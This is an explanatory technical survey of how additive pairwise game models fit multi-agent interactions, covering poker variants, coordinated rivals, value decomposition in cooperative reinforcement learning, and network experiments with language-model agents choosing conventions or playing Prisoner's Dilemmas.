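Suppose λ is 1 and player 1 always bets. The table shows player 1's average payoff from the shared pot when each of the others bets on only one kind of card.

| | Player 3 bets only on low | Player 3 bets only on high |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 bets only on low | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| Player 2 bets only on high | −1/16 | −1/8 |

The mixed second difference is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/8 = 1/4, so δ is at least 1/16. The linear program shows that it is exactly 1/16. For other weights δ is λ/16, because the error of the best additive approximation is proportional to the shared pot and the side pots add no error.

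This error is small. Leaving out the shared pot would cause an error of up to λ/4, the most the pot can change a player's average payoff. The best additive game removes three quarters of that error. When λ is 1, δ is about 2% of the 3 that a player can win in a single round. A game with a minor shared element may therefore still be close to additive, unlike Goofspiel, where nothing is settled in pairs.

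Li and Huang draw a design rule from these games. If players settle all payments in pairs, and third parties affect a pair's payments only through chance, the game is exactly additive. In an early version of pairpot, the shared pot depended on the ranking of all three cards but not on any player's actions, so the game's δ was zero even though the pot involved everyone. Similarly, two trading programs could let their payment depend on the weather, or on a price that no agent in the group can influence, and the game would still be additive. If the payment depended on whether a third program had also placed an order, the game would generally not be additive.

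Pairwise payments do not guarantee additivity if agents can see and respond to one another. Suppose the players in pairwise showdown acted in public, with player 1 first, player 3 second and player 2 last, and every pot still had only two players. When player 2 holds the lowest card, it could plan to copy player 3 instead of always checking. A bet by player 2 in those hands earns player 1 an extra 1, but it happens only if player 2 has adopted the plan and player 3 bets. Player 2 has the lowest card a quarter of the time, so *D* is 1/4 and δ is at least 1/16. A designer who wants additivity must therefore control what agents can observe as well as how they pay one another.

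### Whole games and trained strategies

These distances are much larger than those measured on trained strategies. In MacQueen and Wright's Leduc experiment, δ averaged 0.009 across 30 sets of strategies and never exceeded 0.021. The gap also appears within Leduc itself, because the argument about always calling or always folding works there too. Suppose player 3 bets in the first round after two checks, and anyone still in the hand checks in the second round. Player 3 again averages 2 if both others fold, 0.5 if one calls and 0 if both call, because the players who stay in have equal chances. For Leduc as a whole, δ is therefore at least 0.25, more than 25 times the average for the trained strategies.

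In Kuhn poker, δ for the whole game is at least 270 times the average MacQueen found for trained strategies. Trained players don't fold or call with every card, so they avoid many of the outcomes that are hardest to fit. The strategies in these experiments were also fairly similar to one another, which makes their payoffs easier to approximate.

A small δ for a whole game would support claims about any opponent, including one that nobody has built yet. Together with subgame stability, it limits how much an agent trained by self-play can lose. δ depends only on the game's rules, so a designer can calculate it before training any agents.

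A large δ doesn't show that trained agents are in danger. The Bad Card game, for example, becomes additive once players stop using dominated actions. Whether players reach the outcomes that make a game non-additive depends on the players, so it can't be determined from the rules alone.

The small δ values measured in Leduc poker support claims only about agents like those tested. The theorem behind them covers every strategy the training method could produce, whereas the experiment sampled 30 groups of strategies at a time. Applying the result to all players trained with CFR+ assumes these samples are typical. A developer would also have to measure δ again whenever a new kind of agent joined.

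Researchers could now test whether the good fit persists closer to equilibrium by repeating the experiment with more precise strategies. In the original runs, a player could gain up to 0.013 by deviating. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a solver that reduces this to about 0.000001 on a version of three-player Leduc. Repeating the experiment this way would not, however, make the opponents more varied.

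### A safety check that does not need additivity

Some guarantees for many players need only a constant total payoff. One example is the check that Li and Huang developed for poker programs that refine a precomputed strategy during play. It limits how much a refinement can raise the best-response gap. If player *i* refines its strategy for one situation, then

new gap ≤ old gap + *A* + *e* + *M* + Θ.

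*A* is the most that player *i* could have gained by changing only its play in that situation, and *e* is the part of this gain that the refinement does not capture. *M* is the sum, over the opponents, of how much more each could now get there by playing its best response than the old strategy gave it. Θ is a bound on how much the refinement can change the players' total payoff.

In the proof, an opponent's possible gain can grow either because its best response earns more or because its actual payoff falls. *M* covers the first case. In the second, if the total payoff is constant, whatever the opponent loses must go to the other players. Player *i* gains *A* − *e*, and each remaining opponent gains no more than its share of *M*. The proof doesn't depend on how much each player took from each other player, so the payoffs need not split into pairs.

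Θ is zero in any constant-sum game, including Kuhn poker, even though Kuhn poker has a large δ. It is also zero in the pairpot games, where the shared pot only moves money between players. One can replace Θ with 2*n*δ, because a game close to a constant-sum polymatrix game has a nearly constant total payoff. But for Kuhn poker this would add at least 6 to the bound, which is more than any player can win in a hand.

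Li and Huang compared versions of the check on 162 refinements in random three-player games. They counted the 19 refinements that raised the gap by more than 0.02 as harmful and the other 143 as safe. Every version rejected all the harmful refinements. Of the 143 safe ones, the version based on δ accepted 2, the version based on Θ accepted 19, and the most discriminating version, which uses the players' actual payoff changes and their earlier best-response gains, accepted 104.

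In three-player poker, the standard refinement method was harmful in 29% of cases on Kuhn and 2% on Leduc. The most selective check rejected all the harmful refinements while accepting 41% of refinements on Kuhn and 86% on Leduc. With six players, the check took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the refinement itself.

The check still works if the total payoff varies a little. When the house takes up to 10% of each pot, capped at one chip, Θ is at most 8.4% of the largest payoff on Kuhn and 0.7% on Leduc. But the theorem applies only to refinements that calculate play to the end of the game. Programs for larger games often look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the rest, and extending the guarantee to them is still an open problem.

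## What goes wrong when interactions are not additive

If two agents together can do something to a third that neither does alone, a polymatrix model of the group is wrong. The consequences depend on what someone uses the model for. A developer who tests agents in pairs can miss a breakdown that occurs only with three. An agent can lose more to rivals who coordinate than to those who act separately. The fast methods for finding equilibria stop working. A team that learns to value its actions as a sum can settle on the wrong actions.

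### A breakdown that tests of pairs miss

Three agents can each use a shared service or stay away. Staying away earns 0. Using the service earns 1 if at most one other agent uses it, and −2 if both of the others do, because three users overload it.

A developer who tests the agents alone and in pairs sees nothing wrong, because a user's payoff is 1 alone and stays at 1 when either of the others joins. If payoffs were additive, adding both would also change nothing, so the developer would predict 1 for the full group. The actual payoff is −2, which makes the mixed second difference −2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −3.

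Any additive table must be off by at least a quarter of that difference, or 3/4, in at least one entry. The last column below achieves this minimum.

| Others using the service | Actual payoff | Predicted from pairs | Best additive table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | −2 | 1 | −1.25 |

The best additive table is wrong in every row, including the rows that the pair tests got exactly right. It does show that a third user would lose by joining, but computing it requires first running all three agents together.

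In the table predicted from pairs, using the service looks best for each agent whatever the others do. All three agents would use it and lose 6 in total, although the developer expected them to gain 3. In the real game, it is stable for exactly two agents to use the service, and the total payoff is then 2.

Testing slightly larger groups does not solve the problem. A service that works with ten users and fails with eleven passes every test of ten agents or fewer, and 20 agents form 184,756 groups of ten. Adding the 20 agents one at a time until all are running takes only 20 runs per sequence, and would expose the overload when the eleventh joined. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) does this with the variables in a statistical model, adding them in many random orders and recording how much each one improves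 the prediction. When the outcome is the product of three variables, the large improvement comes only when the third is added, whichever it is. The paper uses only synthetic data, though, and a sequence can miss a joint effect if an agent added earlier hides it.

### Rivals who share a coin

An agent picks one of two sites, X or Y, and two rivals each pick one too. Suppose first that the agent loses 1/2 for each rival at its site. Let *q* and *r* be the probabilities that the rivals pick X. The agent's average loss is (*q* + *r*)/2 at X and 1 − (*q* + *r*)/2 at Y. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. The rivals can make both exactly 1/2 by choosing *q* + *r* = 1. They can do this by flipping separate coins, sharing one coin or taking one site each, because the average loss depends only on *q* and *r*.

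Now suppose the agent loses 1 if both rivals are at its site, and nothing otherwise. If the rivals choose independently, the average loss is *qr* at X and (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) at Y. The product of these losses is *q*(1 − *q*) × *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The two losses therefore can't both exceed 1/4, so an agent that knows *q* and *r* can choose a site where its average loss is 1/4 or less. The rivals can force a loss of 1/4 by each flipping a fair coin. If they instead secretly use one coin flip to choose the same site, the agent loses 1/2 on average at either site. They can't force a larger loss, because the agent can limit its average loss to 1/2 by flipping its own coin.

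Coordination multiplies the loss that rivals can force by a larger factor when there are more sites and more rivals. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, analysed the same game with *m* sites and *k* rivals, all of whom must be at the agent's site to harm it. Coordinated rivals can force an average loss of 1/*m*, and independent ones only 1/*m*ᵏ. With ten sites and three rivals, these losses are 1/10 and 1/1,000. Basilico and colleagues proved that no game with the same numbers of rivals and actions has a larger ratio if the rivals' payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) cites a bound by Schulman and Vazirani on the difference instead of the ratio. For two rivals with two actions each who can force an average loss of 1/2 by coordinating, the bound is 1/4, which equals the difference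 in the two-site game.

These are worst cases. When Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, coordination raised the rivals' payoff by only about 15% in three-player games with many actions, and not much more with five players. The effect can be different in games with more structure. In a standard model of firms that compete on price, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of possible prices grew, so it may matter more among pricing programs than the random games suggest.

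The joint loss also makes it matter who commits first. The agent loses at least 1/2 if it has to reveal its probabilities, because both rivals then go to its likelier site, but at most 1/4 if independent rivals have to reveal theirs. When the agent instead loses 1/2 per rival, both bounds are 1/2, as the minmax theorem implies.

Equilibrium analysis also gives less precise predictions when interactions are not additive. Suppose the rivals gain whatever the agent loses. If both rivals are at Y and the agent is at X, the agent loses nothing, and neither rival gains by moving to X alone, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, all three choose between X and Y by coin flip, and the agent loses 1/4 on average. If each rival instead does 1/2 damage independently, the agent loses 1/2 on average in every equilibrium.

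Rivals can coordinate their random choices without exchanging messages. For example, two copies of a program that start from the same random seed can make the same "random" choice every time. If an agent adapts to its rivals' habits, a developer who tests it against independently randomising opponents could therefore underestimate its losses by half. An agent that always flips a fair coin loses 1/2 against two rivals who agree to go to X every time. In a polymatrix game, the rivals would not need to agree, because each can choose its most damaging action independently.

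### Which guarantees lapse

Linear programming no longer applies to the two-site game with a joint loss, because the agent's average loss contains the product *qr*. It works again if the rivals can coordinate fully, because the team then acts as one player in a two-player zero-sum game, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains. But that player has a separate action for every combination of its members' actions, so the linear program grows exponentially with the size of the team.

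Basilico and colleagues used a general-purpose non-linear solver to find the best strategy for independent teammates, with a limit of an hour per game. With two teammates and one adversary, it usually found the exact answer when each player had up to 15 actions. With up to 130 actions each, the best solution it found was worth, on average, more than 70% of its upper bound on the best possible value. In larger games it gave no useful bound or ran out of memory. Teammates who act independently are less dangerous to an adversary than coordinated ones, but their best strategy is harder to compute.

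Even a small game can have an equilibrium that methods for polymatrix games cannot return. Suppose all three agents use the shared service with the same probability *p*. For each agent, the chance that both others use it is *p*², so using it gives an average payoff of 1 − 3*p*². Staying away gives 0. The agents are in equilibrium when these payoffs are equal, which happens when *p* is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Lemke's algorithm solves linear equations, so if all payoffs are rational numbers, it can only return rational probabilities, and 1/√3 is irrational.

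Learning guarantees no longer hold because each player's average play, taken separately, doesn't contain enough information. If the two rivals go to X together on odd days and to Y together on even days, multiplying their separate averages gives a joint loss of 1/4 a day at either site, but the agent's average loss is 1/2.

The theorem about average play can fail even when the total payoff is constant. In MacQueen and Wright's example, two agents learn to alternate between both playing *a* and both playing *b*. We can add a third agent who has no choices to make and whose payoff is the negative of their combined payoff. The payoffs now always add up to zero, but the first two agents could learn exactly as before, and the separated strategies are still not an equilibrium.

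The guarantee for self-play weakens more gradually, because it includes the distance from additivity as an error term. For the shared service, this term alone is at least 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, half the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

Some results hold without additivity. No-regret learners approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, optimistic learning converges in harmonic games, and Li and Huang's safety check requires only that the total payoff be nearly constant.

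### Teams that learn to add

Researchers who train cooperative teams have used additive approximations for more than a decade. The agents in such a team share one reward and learn how much to expect from each joint action. Eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, so learning a separate value for each is impractical.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced a method, known as VDN, that learns one value function for each agent and adds them up:

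*Q*(*a*) = Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*aᵢ*).

This assumption is much stronger than the one behind polymatrix games. Under VDN, an agent's action contributes the same amount whatever anyone else does, so its best action never depends on its teammates, whereas in a polymatrix game it can depend on every neighbour. The counterpart of a polymatrix game is a sum over pairs of agents, Σ *Qᵢⱼ*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*), which researchers call a coordination graph. An agent can't influence the terms for pairs that don't include it, so we can drop them from its payoff. The team is then playing a coordination polymatrix game whose potential is the team's reward.

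*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) showed how VDN can go wrong with only two agents. One agent first chooses between two games. The safe game gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The risky game gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The agents explored at random until they had seen every outcome many times. The table shows the values they learned for the risky game.

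| Agents choosing B | Actual reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| One | 1 | 2.31 or 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Both | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

The mixed second difference is 8 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 6, so any sum of single-agent terms must be off by at least 1.5 for some pair of choices, while a table with an entry for each pair would have no error. The sum with the smallest average squared error is off by exactly 1.5 for every pair and gives 6.5 when both agents choose B. That is less than the 7 from the safe game, so VDN chose the safe game and earned 7 instead of 8.

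Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, combines the agents' values with a neural network instead of adding them. The network can take any form in which raising one agent's value never lowers the total, so each agent can still choose its best action alone. In battles in the computer game StarCraft II, QMIX did at least as well as VDN on every map. On two maps with mixed unit types, VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

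QMIX can't represent rewards for which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a game that gives a reward of 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX estimated the value of the best outcome as −12, and its agents received 0. When Hu and colleagues removed the restriction on the network and had the agents mostly choose the actions they currently estimated to be best, the agents learned the correct values and received 12. The unrestricted version also outperformed QMIX on three hard StarCraft maps and three simulated football tasks.

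Their experiments, with five runs for each large task, are better evidence that training usually avoids bad solutions than their explanation is. They argue that solutions that fit the rewards perfectly but lead agents to the wrong joint action are saddle points, which training leaves by itself. But training minimises a weighted average of squared errors, which can't fall below zero, so a perfect fit is a minimum, not a saddle point.

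Later papers discuss the same weakness. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the QMIX-style table with the smallest training error from the best one that still ranks the right joint action first. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which is about teams of language-model agents, repeats the point that VDN can't represent general non-additive interactions.

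### Sums over pairs

Pairwise terms can solve problems that sums over single agents cannot. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) trained eight hunters to catch eight prey on a grid. Two hunters next to the same prey had to strike together to earn a reward of 10, and the team received a penalty if a hunter struck alone. With a penalty of 2, the expected reward for striking is positive only if the partner strikes too with probability above 1/6. Early in training, partners act at random and rarely strike, so a method that values each hunter's action separately learns never to strike.

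VDN, QMIX and independent learners all scored 0 with this penalty. A network that learned a payoff for every pair of hunters solved the task in every run. When the network learned payoffs for only some pairs, arranged in a line, ring or star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. On StarCraft, however, adding pairwise terms to VDN made little difference, so VDN's sum over single agents probably wasn't what limited its performance there.

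Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned values built as sums of terms for single agents, all pairs or all triples in one-shot games for six agents. In the dispersion game, the team should split evenly between two actions. In Aloha, neighbouring radio stations interfere if they transmit together. The climb game gives a reward of 6 if everyone picks one particular action, nothing if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. The penalty game has two such actions and a penalty for mixing them. In the Platonia dilemma, exactly one agent should send a telegram. The table shows how much reward the team lost by choosing the joint action with the highest learned value.

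| Game | Best reward | Lost with single agents | Lost with pairs | Lost with triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Aloha | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Platonia | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

None of these rewards is exactly a sum over pairs, yet a pairwise approximation was enough to find the best action in three of the five games. The approximation can do this without getting every value right, as long as it ranks the best action first.

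Counting pairs explains the Platonia result. Suppose *k* of *n* interchangeable agents choose to send. They form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs in which both send and *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs in which one does. A sum over pairs that treats all agents alike is therefore a quadratic function of *k*. The reward is 6 when *k* is 1 and 0 otherwise, which no quadratic can match. The quadratic with the smallest average squared error over all joint actions predicts 3 when one agent sends and 5.6 when nobody does. A team that chooses the joint action with the highest predicted reward therefore sends nothing and receives 0. Adding triples allows a cubic function, but in this game the best cubic is the same quadratic.

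More flexible sums don't always lead to better choices. In the climb game, sums over triples of agents had a smaller average error than sums over pairs, but they gave the best joint action a large negative value. Castellini and colleagues trained on joint actions drawn at random, and only one of the 729 was the best, so a large error on it hardly affected the average. A learner that tries promising actions more often might do better.

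Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, found the same problem with four agents who choose between a safe game that pays 7 and a second game that pays 8 if all four choose B and at most 0.3 otherwise. The best quadratic fit predicts about 5.7 for four Bs. The pairwise network learned a value of 5.89, so it chose the safe game. When they combined the pairwise payoffs through a non-linear network, it learned a value of 8.02 and correctly chose the second game.

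When payoffs add over pairs, agents can look for the best joint action by passing messages to their neighbours, although they may not find it if the network of agents has loops. When payoffs are combined non-linearly, finding the best joint action is NP-hard in general. The exact method of Kang and colleagues solves a separate pairwise problem for every on-off setting of the hidden units in the neural network that combines the payoffs, so ten units require 1,024 problems. A faster version reduced the running time by 50 to 65% but may stop at a joint action that is only locally best.

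Agents also need to coordinate when they act, even if a pairwise model of their reward is perfect. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves this with a two-agent game in which the reward is exactly the sum of a value for each agent and one term for the pair. If each agent looks only at its own value, both choose action 1, although the best outcome is for both to choose action 0.

### Richer models and what they cost

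The most general fix is to list an agent's payoff for every combination of its own and its neighbours' actions, as a graphical game does. This takes only eight numbers for the shared service with three agents, but more than a million for an agent with 19 neighbours when each agent has two actions.

| Model of one agent's payoff | Numbers for 19 neighbours | Joint effects it can represent |
|---|---|---|
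| Payoffs for pairs | 76 | None |
| Terms for three agents | 1,368 | Those of two neighbours at a time |
| Counts of users | 40 | Any, if the neighbours are interchangeable |
| Full table | 1,048,576 | Any |

A full table also takes a lot of data to fill. In the climb game, a network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions rarely found the best one after 100,000 examples. Approximate equilibria are also harder to compute, because the hardness threshold for graphical games rises with the number of neighbours.

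Adding terms for groups of three takes less work. The shared service needs only one such term, which subtracts 3 from a user's payoff when both other agents are also using it. This correction is easy if the developer already knows which agents can overload the service. Otherwise, the developer has to take measurements for every group of three, and there are 1,140 such groups among 20 agents and 161,700 among 100. Terms for three agents also can't capture a failure that happens only when four agents act together.

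Payoffs that depend on counts suit the shared service best, because it doesn't matter which agents use it. With 20 agents, 20 numbers describe the payoff from using the service, one for each possible number of other users, even if the service fails suddenly when an eleventh agent uses it. This is the idea behind congestion games, in which agents choose among resources and the payoff from each resource depends on how many agents use it.

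Congestion games have a potential, as coordination networks do. For the shared service, the potential at a given number of users is the sum of what a user earns at each number from one up to that number. A user earns 1 when there are one or two users and −2 when there are three, so the potential is 0, 1, 2 and 0 for zero to three users. Agents who take turns improving their own payoffs always raise the potential, so they stop at two users, where it is highest. A joint effect therefore need not make a game hard to predict, although agents can take a very long time to reach a stable outcome when there are many overlapping resources.

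Action-graph games extend the idea by letting an agent's payoff depend on its own action and on how many agents chose each of a few related actions, such as using neighbouring sites. If 19 other agents choose among three actions, there are 210 possible sets of counts, compared with more than a billion joint actions. This reduction is lost if the agents are too different to count together, as when one program sends a service a thousand requests a second and another sends one an hour. Dividing agents into a few types helps, but each new type makes the payoff table longer.

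The last repair keeps the polymatrix form and adds artificial agents. Each of the three original agents gets a watcher that can raise a flag. A watcher that raises its flag earns 1 for each of the other two original agents that use the service, minus a fixed 1.5, and a watcher that keeps its flag down earns 0. The watcher therefore raises the flag only if both of them use the service. An agent that uses the service earns 1 if its watcher's flag is down and −2 if it is up. There are now six agents instead of three, but every payoff is a sum over pairs. The outcomes in which exactly two of the original agents use the service are still equilibria.

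The imitation fails when agents randomise, because a watcher responds to the average number of other users, while the real payoff depends on how often the other two agents use the service at the same time. The new game has an equilibrium where every agent uses the service with probability 3/4 and every watcher raises its flag with probability 1/3, so users break even. If agents used the service with the same probability in the real game, the other two would both use it 9/16 of the time, and a user would lose about 0.69 on average.

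Adding more artificial agents can reduce the error. The proof in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* writes the product of three variables as a combination of cubes, then uses auxiliary variables to approximate the slope of each cube in small steps. The approximation holds only when the auxiliary variables have reached a solution, so it is of little use for predicting what happens while agents are still learning. The enlarged game also need not be constant-sum, so artificial agents can represent a joint effect through pairwise interactions without making the game's equilibria any easier to find.

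## Experiments with language-model agents

In most published experiments with groups of language-model agents, researchers designed each agent's payoff to be the sum of its payoffs from interactions with individual neighbours. Even with such payoffs, testing agents in pairs can lead to wrong predictions about the group, because how an agent treats one neighbour may depend on what the others are doing.

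### Additive payoffs and additive responses

The environment determines whether payoffs are additive, so anyone who knows its rules can check for additivity with the mixed second difference, without running any agents. An agent's response is how its action probabilities depend on what others have done, and for language models this can be found only by experiment.

In a polymatrix game, an agent's payoff is a sum over its neighbours, but even a perfectly rational agent's response to them need not be additive. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, each using convention A or B, and earns 1 for each one it matches. If the third neighbour uses B, the agent's best choice is A when both of the others use A, and B otherwise. Switching both of them from B to A therefore changes its choice, although switching either one alone would not. The mixed second difference of its probability of choosing A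 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, whereas an additive response would give 0.

The exploring learners that Hussain and colleagues simulated respond more smoothly. With an exploration rate of 1, such an agent would choose A with probability 5% if neither of the first two neighbours used A, 27% if one did and 73% if both did. The mixed second difference is still 0.24, but the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is −3, −1 and 1 in these cases, so each neighbour that switches to A adds exactly 2. For this kind of learner, the log odds are additive whenever the payoffs are, so they are a better guide than the probabilities to whether an agent weighs its neighbours separately.

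### Prisoner's Dilemmas on a network

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) had 50 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their neighbours. Both players got 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. An agent's total payoff was the sum of its payoffs from the games with its neighbours. All the agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and their prompts assigned them Myers-Briggs personality types.

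An agent could cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against another, which a polymatrix game does not allow. In terms of payoffs, the network was therefore a set of separate two-agent games, and its shape should make no difference. Game theory also predicts that everyone defects if the number of rounds is fixed and known. Agents without personalities came close to this in isolated pairs, cooperating 7% of the time. Agents with personalities averaged 49%, with "thinking" types at 22% and "feeling" types at 76%.

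On the networks, each prompt also included the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round. The table shows the share of neighbouring pairs in which both agents cooperated, with and without this information. Qiu made the small-world networks by randomly rewiring some of the links in regular lattices. In the scale-free network, a few hubs had many neighbours.

| Network | With news of neighbours | Without it |
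|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 0.478 | 0.242 |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 0.456 | 0.246 |
| Small-world, 50% rewired | 0.367 | 0.248 |
| Scale-free | 0.420 | 0.234 |

Removing the news almost eliminated the differences between networks. The payoffs stayed the same, so the differences must have come from how the agents responded to the news. How an agent treated one neighbour depended on the information it had about the others.

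In Qiu's experiment, the news seems to have raised cooperation on the regular network well above the level that tests of pairs would predict. Qiu instead describes the drop without the news as a collapse of cooperation, but individual agents still cooperated about 43% of the time without it, not far below the 49% in isolated pairs. With the news, they cooperated about 67% of the time. The network rates can be calculated from the average payoff and the share of mutual cooperation, because a pair in which only one agent cooperates averages 2.5 per agent.

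The effect of network shape is less certain. Qiu attributes the regular network's lead to tight local clusters that protect cooperators, but that network was the least clustered. Its clustering coefficient, which measures how likely an agent's neighbours are to be neighbours of one another, was 0.09, compared with 0.14 to 0.34 for the others. Changing the random seed moved the regular network's figure from 0.48 to 0.65, more than any difference between shapes in the table. Still, the regular network came first with all three seeds.

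Hubs had a large influence. Giving the five best-connected agents in the scale-free network a cooperative personality raised mutual cooperation from 44% of pairs to 68%, and giving them a competitive one lowered it to 28%. This could occur without any joint effect, because a hub plays in many pairs and its personality would change the average even if the pairs were unrelated.

The experiment therefore combines additive payoffs with responses that carry over from one pair to another. It can't show whether the influences of several neighbours add up, because the prompts gave only the percentage of neighbours who had cooperated and the majority's choice. A sudden change in behaviour at 50% could come from the line stating the majority's choice, which switches at exactly that point.

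### Sixteen agents choosing a convention

Two studies from 2026 used coordination games, for which theory makes a clearer prediction. Agents who take turns improving their payoffs should stop at a stable outcome, but different parts of the network may settle on different conventions.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed only the agent's last 2, 5 or 10 interactions and didn't identify the partner, so an agent could not use a separate strategy for each neighbour.

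Four of the networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, had short paths and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and mostly consisted of clusters with few links between them. The table gives averages over runs of 1,600 rounds. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed near its final level.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Matches in last 50 rounds | Rounds to settle |
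|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The centralised networks behaved much like the two triangles that settled on different conventions. When agents had the longer memory, these networks settled quickly and neighbours matched on roughly 21 of the 24 links, but more letters survived than in the decentralised networks. Agents on links between clusters matched less often than others in the same network, as expected when an agent's neighbours disagree. A developer who checked only whether pairs worked well together would miss the group's lack of a common convention.

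The payoffs were the same for every memory length, so the effect of memory comes from how the agents responded. Fictitious play described these responses well. In the version that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert fitted, the expected payoff from a letter is 150*b* − 50, where *b* is the share of remembered partners who chose that letter. The probability of choosing a letter rises exponentially with its expected payoff. At every memory length, this rule fitted the choices better than a rule based on which letters had earned the agent the most.

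Pooling all partners in this way loses nothing here, because the best response in a polymatrix game depends only on average behaviour. Under this rule, every remembered partner who chose a letter also adds the same amount to the log odds. The good fit is therefore some evidence that the agents weighed past encounters separately, though it isn't a strict test, because the rule wasn't compared with one that includes joint effects.

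Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 94% of the time. Populations of these models could still behave differently, because small differences in single decisions can accumulate over many rounds.

### Tipping points in large populations

Querying a language model for every decision would be too slow with thousands of agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using tables of probabilities that earlier work had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The tables give the probability that a model would choose each of two words, such as "young" or "old", for every possible memory of the last five interactions. As before, agents gained by matching their partners.

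Each of four models was tested with eleven pairs of words. In 42 of the 44 combinations, the agents reached consensus in every run on every network tested. Consensus usually took longer on sparse networks, and one combination took 12 times as long when each agent had four neighbours as when any two agents could meet. For two of GPT-4o's word pairs, the sparsest network also reversed which word usually won. For example, "she" won every run against "he" among 10,000 fully connected agents, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

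Passaro and colleagues then started populations in agreement on one word, added agents who always used the other, and measured how large a share of these committed agents was needed to change the convention. In fully connected populations of GPT-4o agents, the median share was 17% when the convention was the word the population preferred and 10% when it was the other word. For Phi-4, the figures were 29% and 26%.

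These thresholds show that an agent's probability of choosing a word was not a sum of separate contributions from the words it remembered. If each remembered word shifted that probability by the same amount, and an agent that remembered only one word always used it, agents would in effect copy a word picked at random from memory. Any committed minority, however small, would then gradually win over everyone else, because its members never switch. A convention can resist a minority of several percent only if a few deviations in an agent's memory have less than a proportional effect on its choice.

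None of this requires non-additive payoffs. Copying the majority of one's last five partners is a sensible rule in a game with additive payoffs. If the other agents followed it, a committed minority would need to make up about 17% of a large, fully connected population to win over the rest, which matches the higher of GPT-4o's two thresholds.

Llama's results depart further from the theory for two word pairs. Fully connected populations of 1,000 or more agents never reached agreement when choosing between "young" and "old" or between "more" and "less". Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium of a coordination game, but agents who choose their best response would leave it as soon as one word became more common. Llama's responses apparently did not favour the more common word strongly enough for the population to agree on it.

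The "young" and "old" populations did reach consensus in every run on two sparse networks in which most agents had about the same number of neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every interaction, consensus disappeared again. Repeated meetings with the same neighbours fill an agent's memory with related choices. In a polymatrix game, this correlation doesn't by itself affect an action's average payoff, but it can change what an agent does if the agent's response is non-additive. Average behaviour alone was therefore not enough to predict what these populations would do.

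The threshold also depended on the committed agents' positions. On the network with the most unequal numbers of neighbours, the median threshold was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. This is unsurprising in a coordination network, because a hub's choice affects many pairs.

### Payoffs that depend on how many take part

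Economists say that a product has network effects if its value to each user grows with the number of users. This sounds like a group effect, but it can be additive over pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, gave 50 GPT-5 agents a choice between taking part in an activity and staying out. Taking part paid

*θ* + *βN* − *p*,

where *θ* was the agent's private value, from 0 to 49, *N* the number of other participants and *p* the price. Each other participant adds *β*, whoever else is there, so the mixed second difference is 2*β* − *β* − *β* + 0 = 0.

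Each agent had to forecast how many agents would take part. In equilibrium, everyone's forecast is correct. With six agents whose values are 1 to 6, a *β* of 0.5 and a price of 4.4, the agents with values 3 to 6 take part. The agent with value 3 expects three others and gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, while the agent with value 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them.

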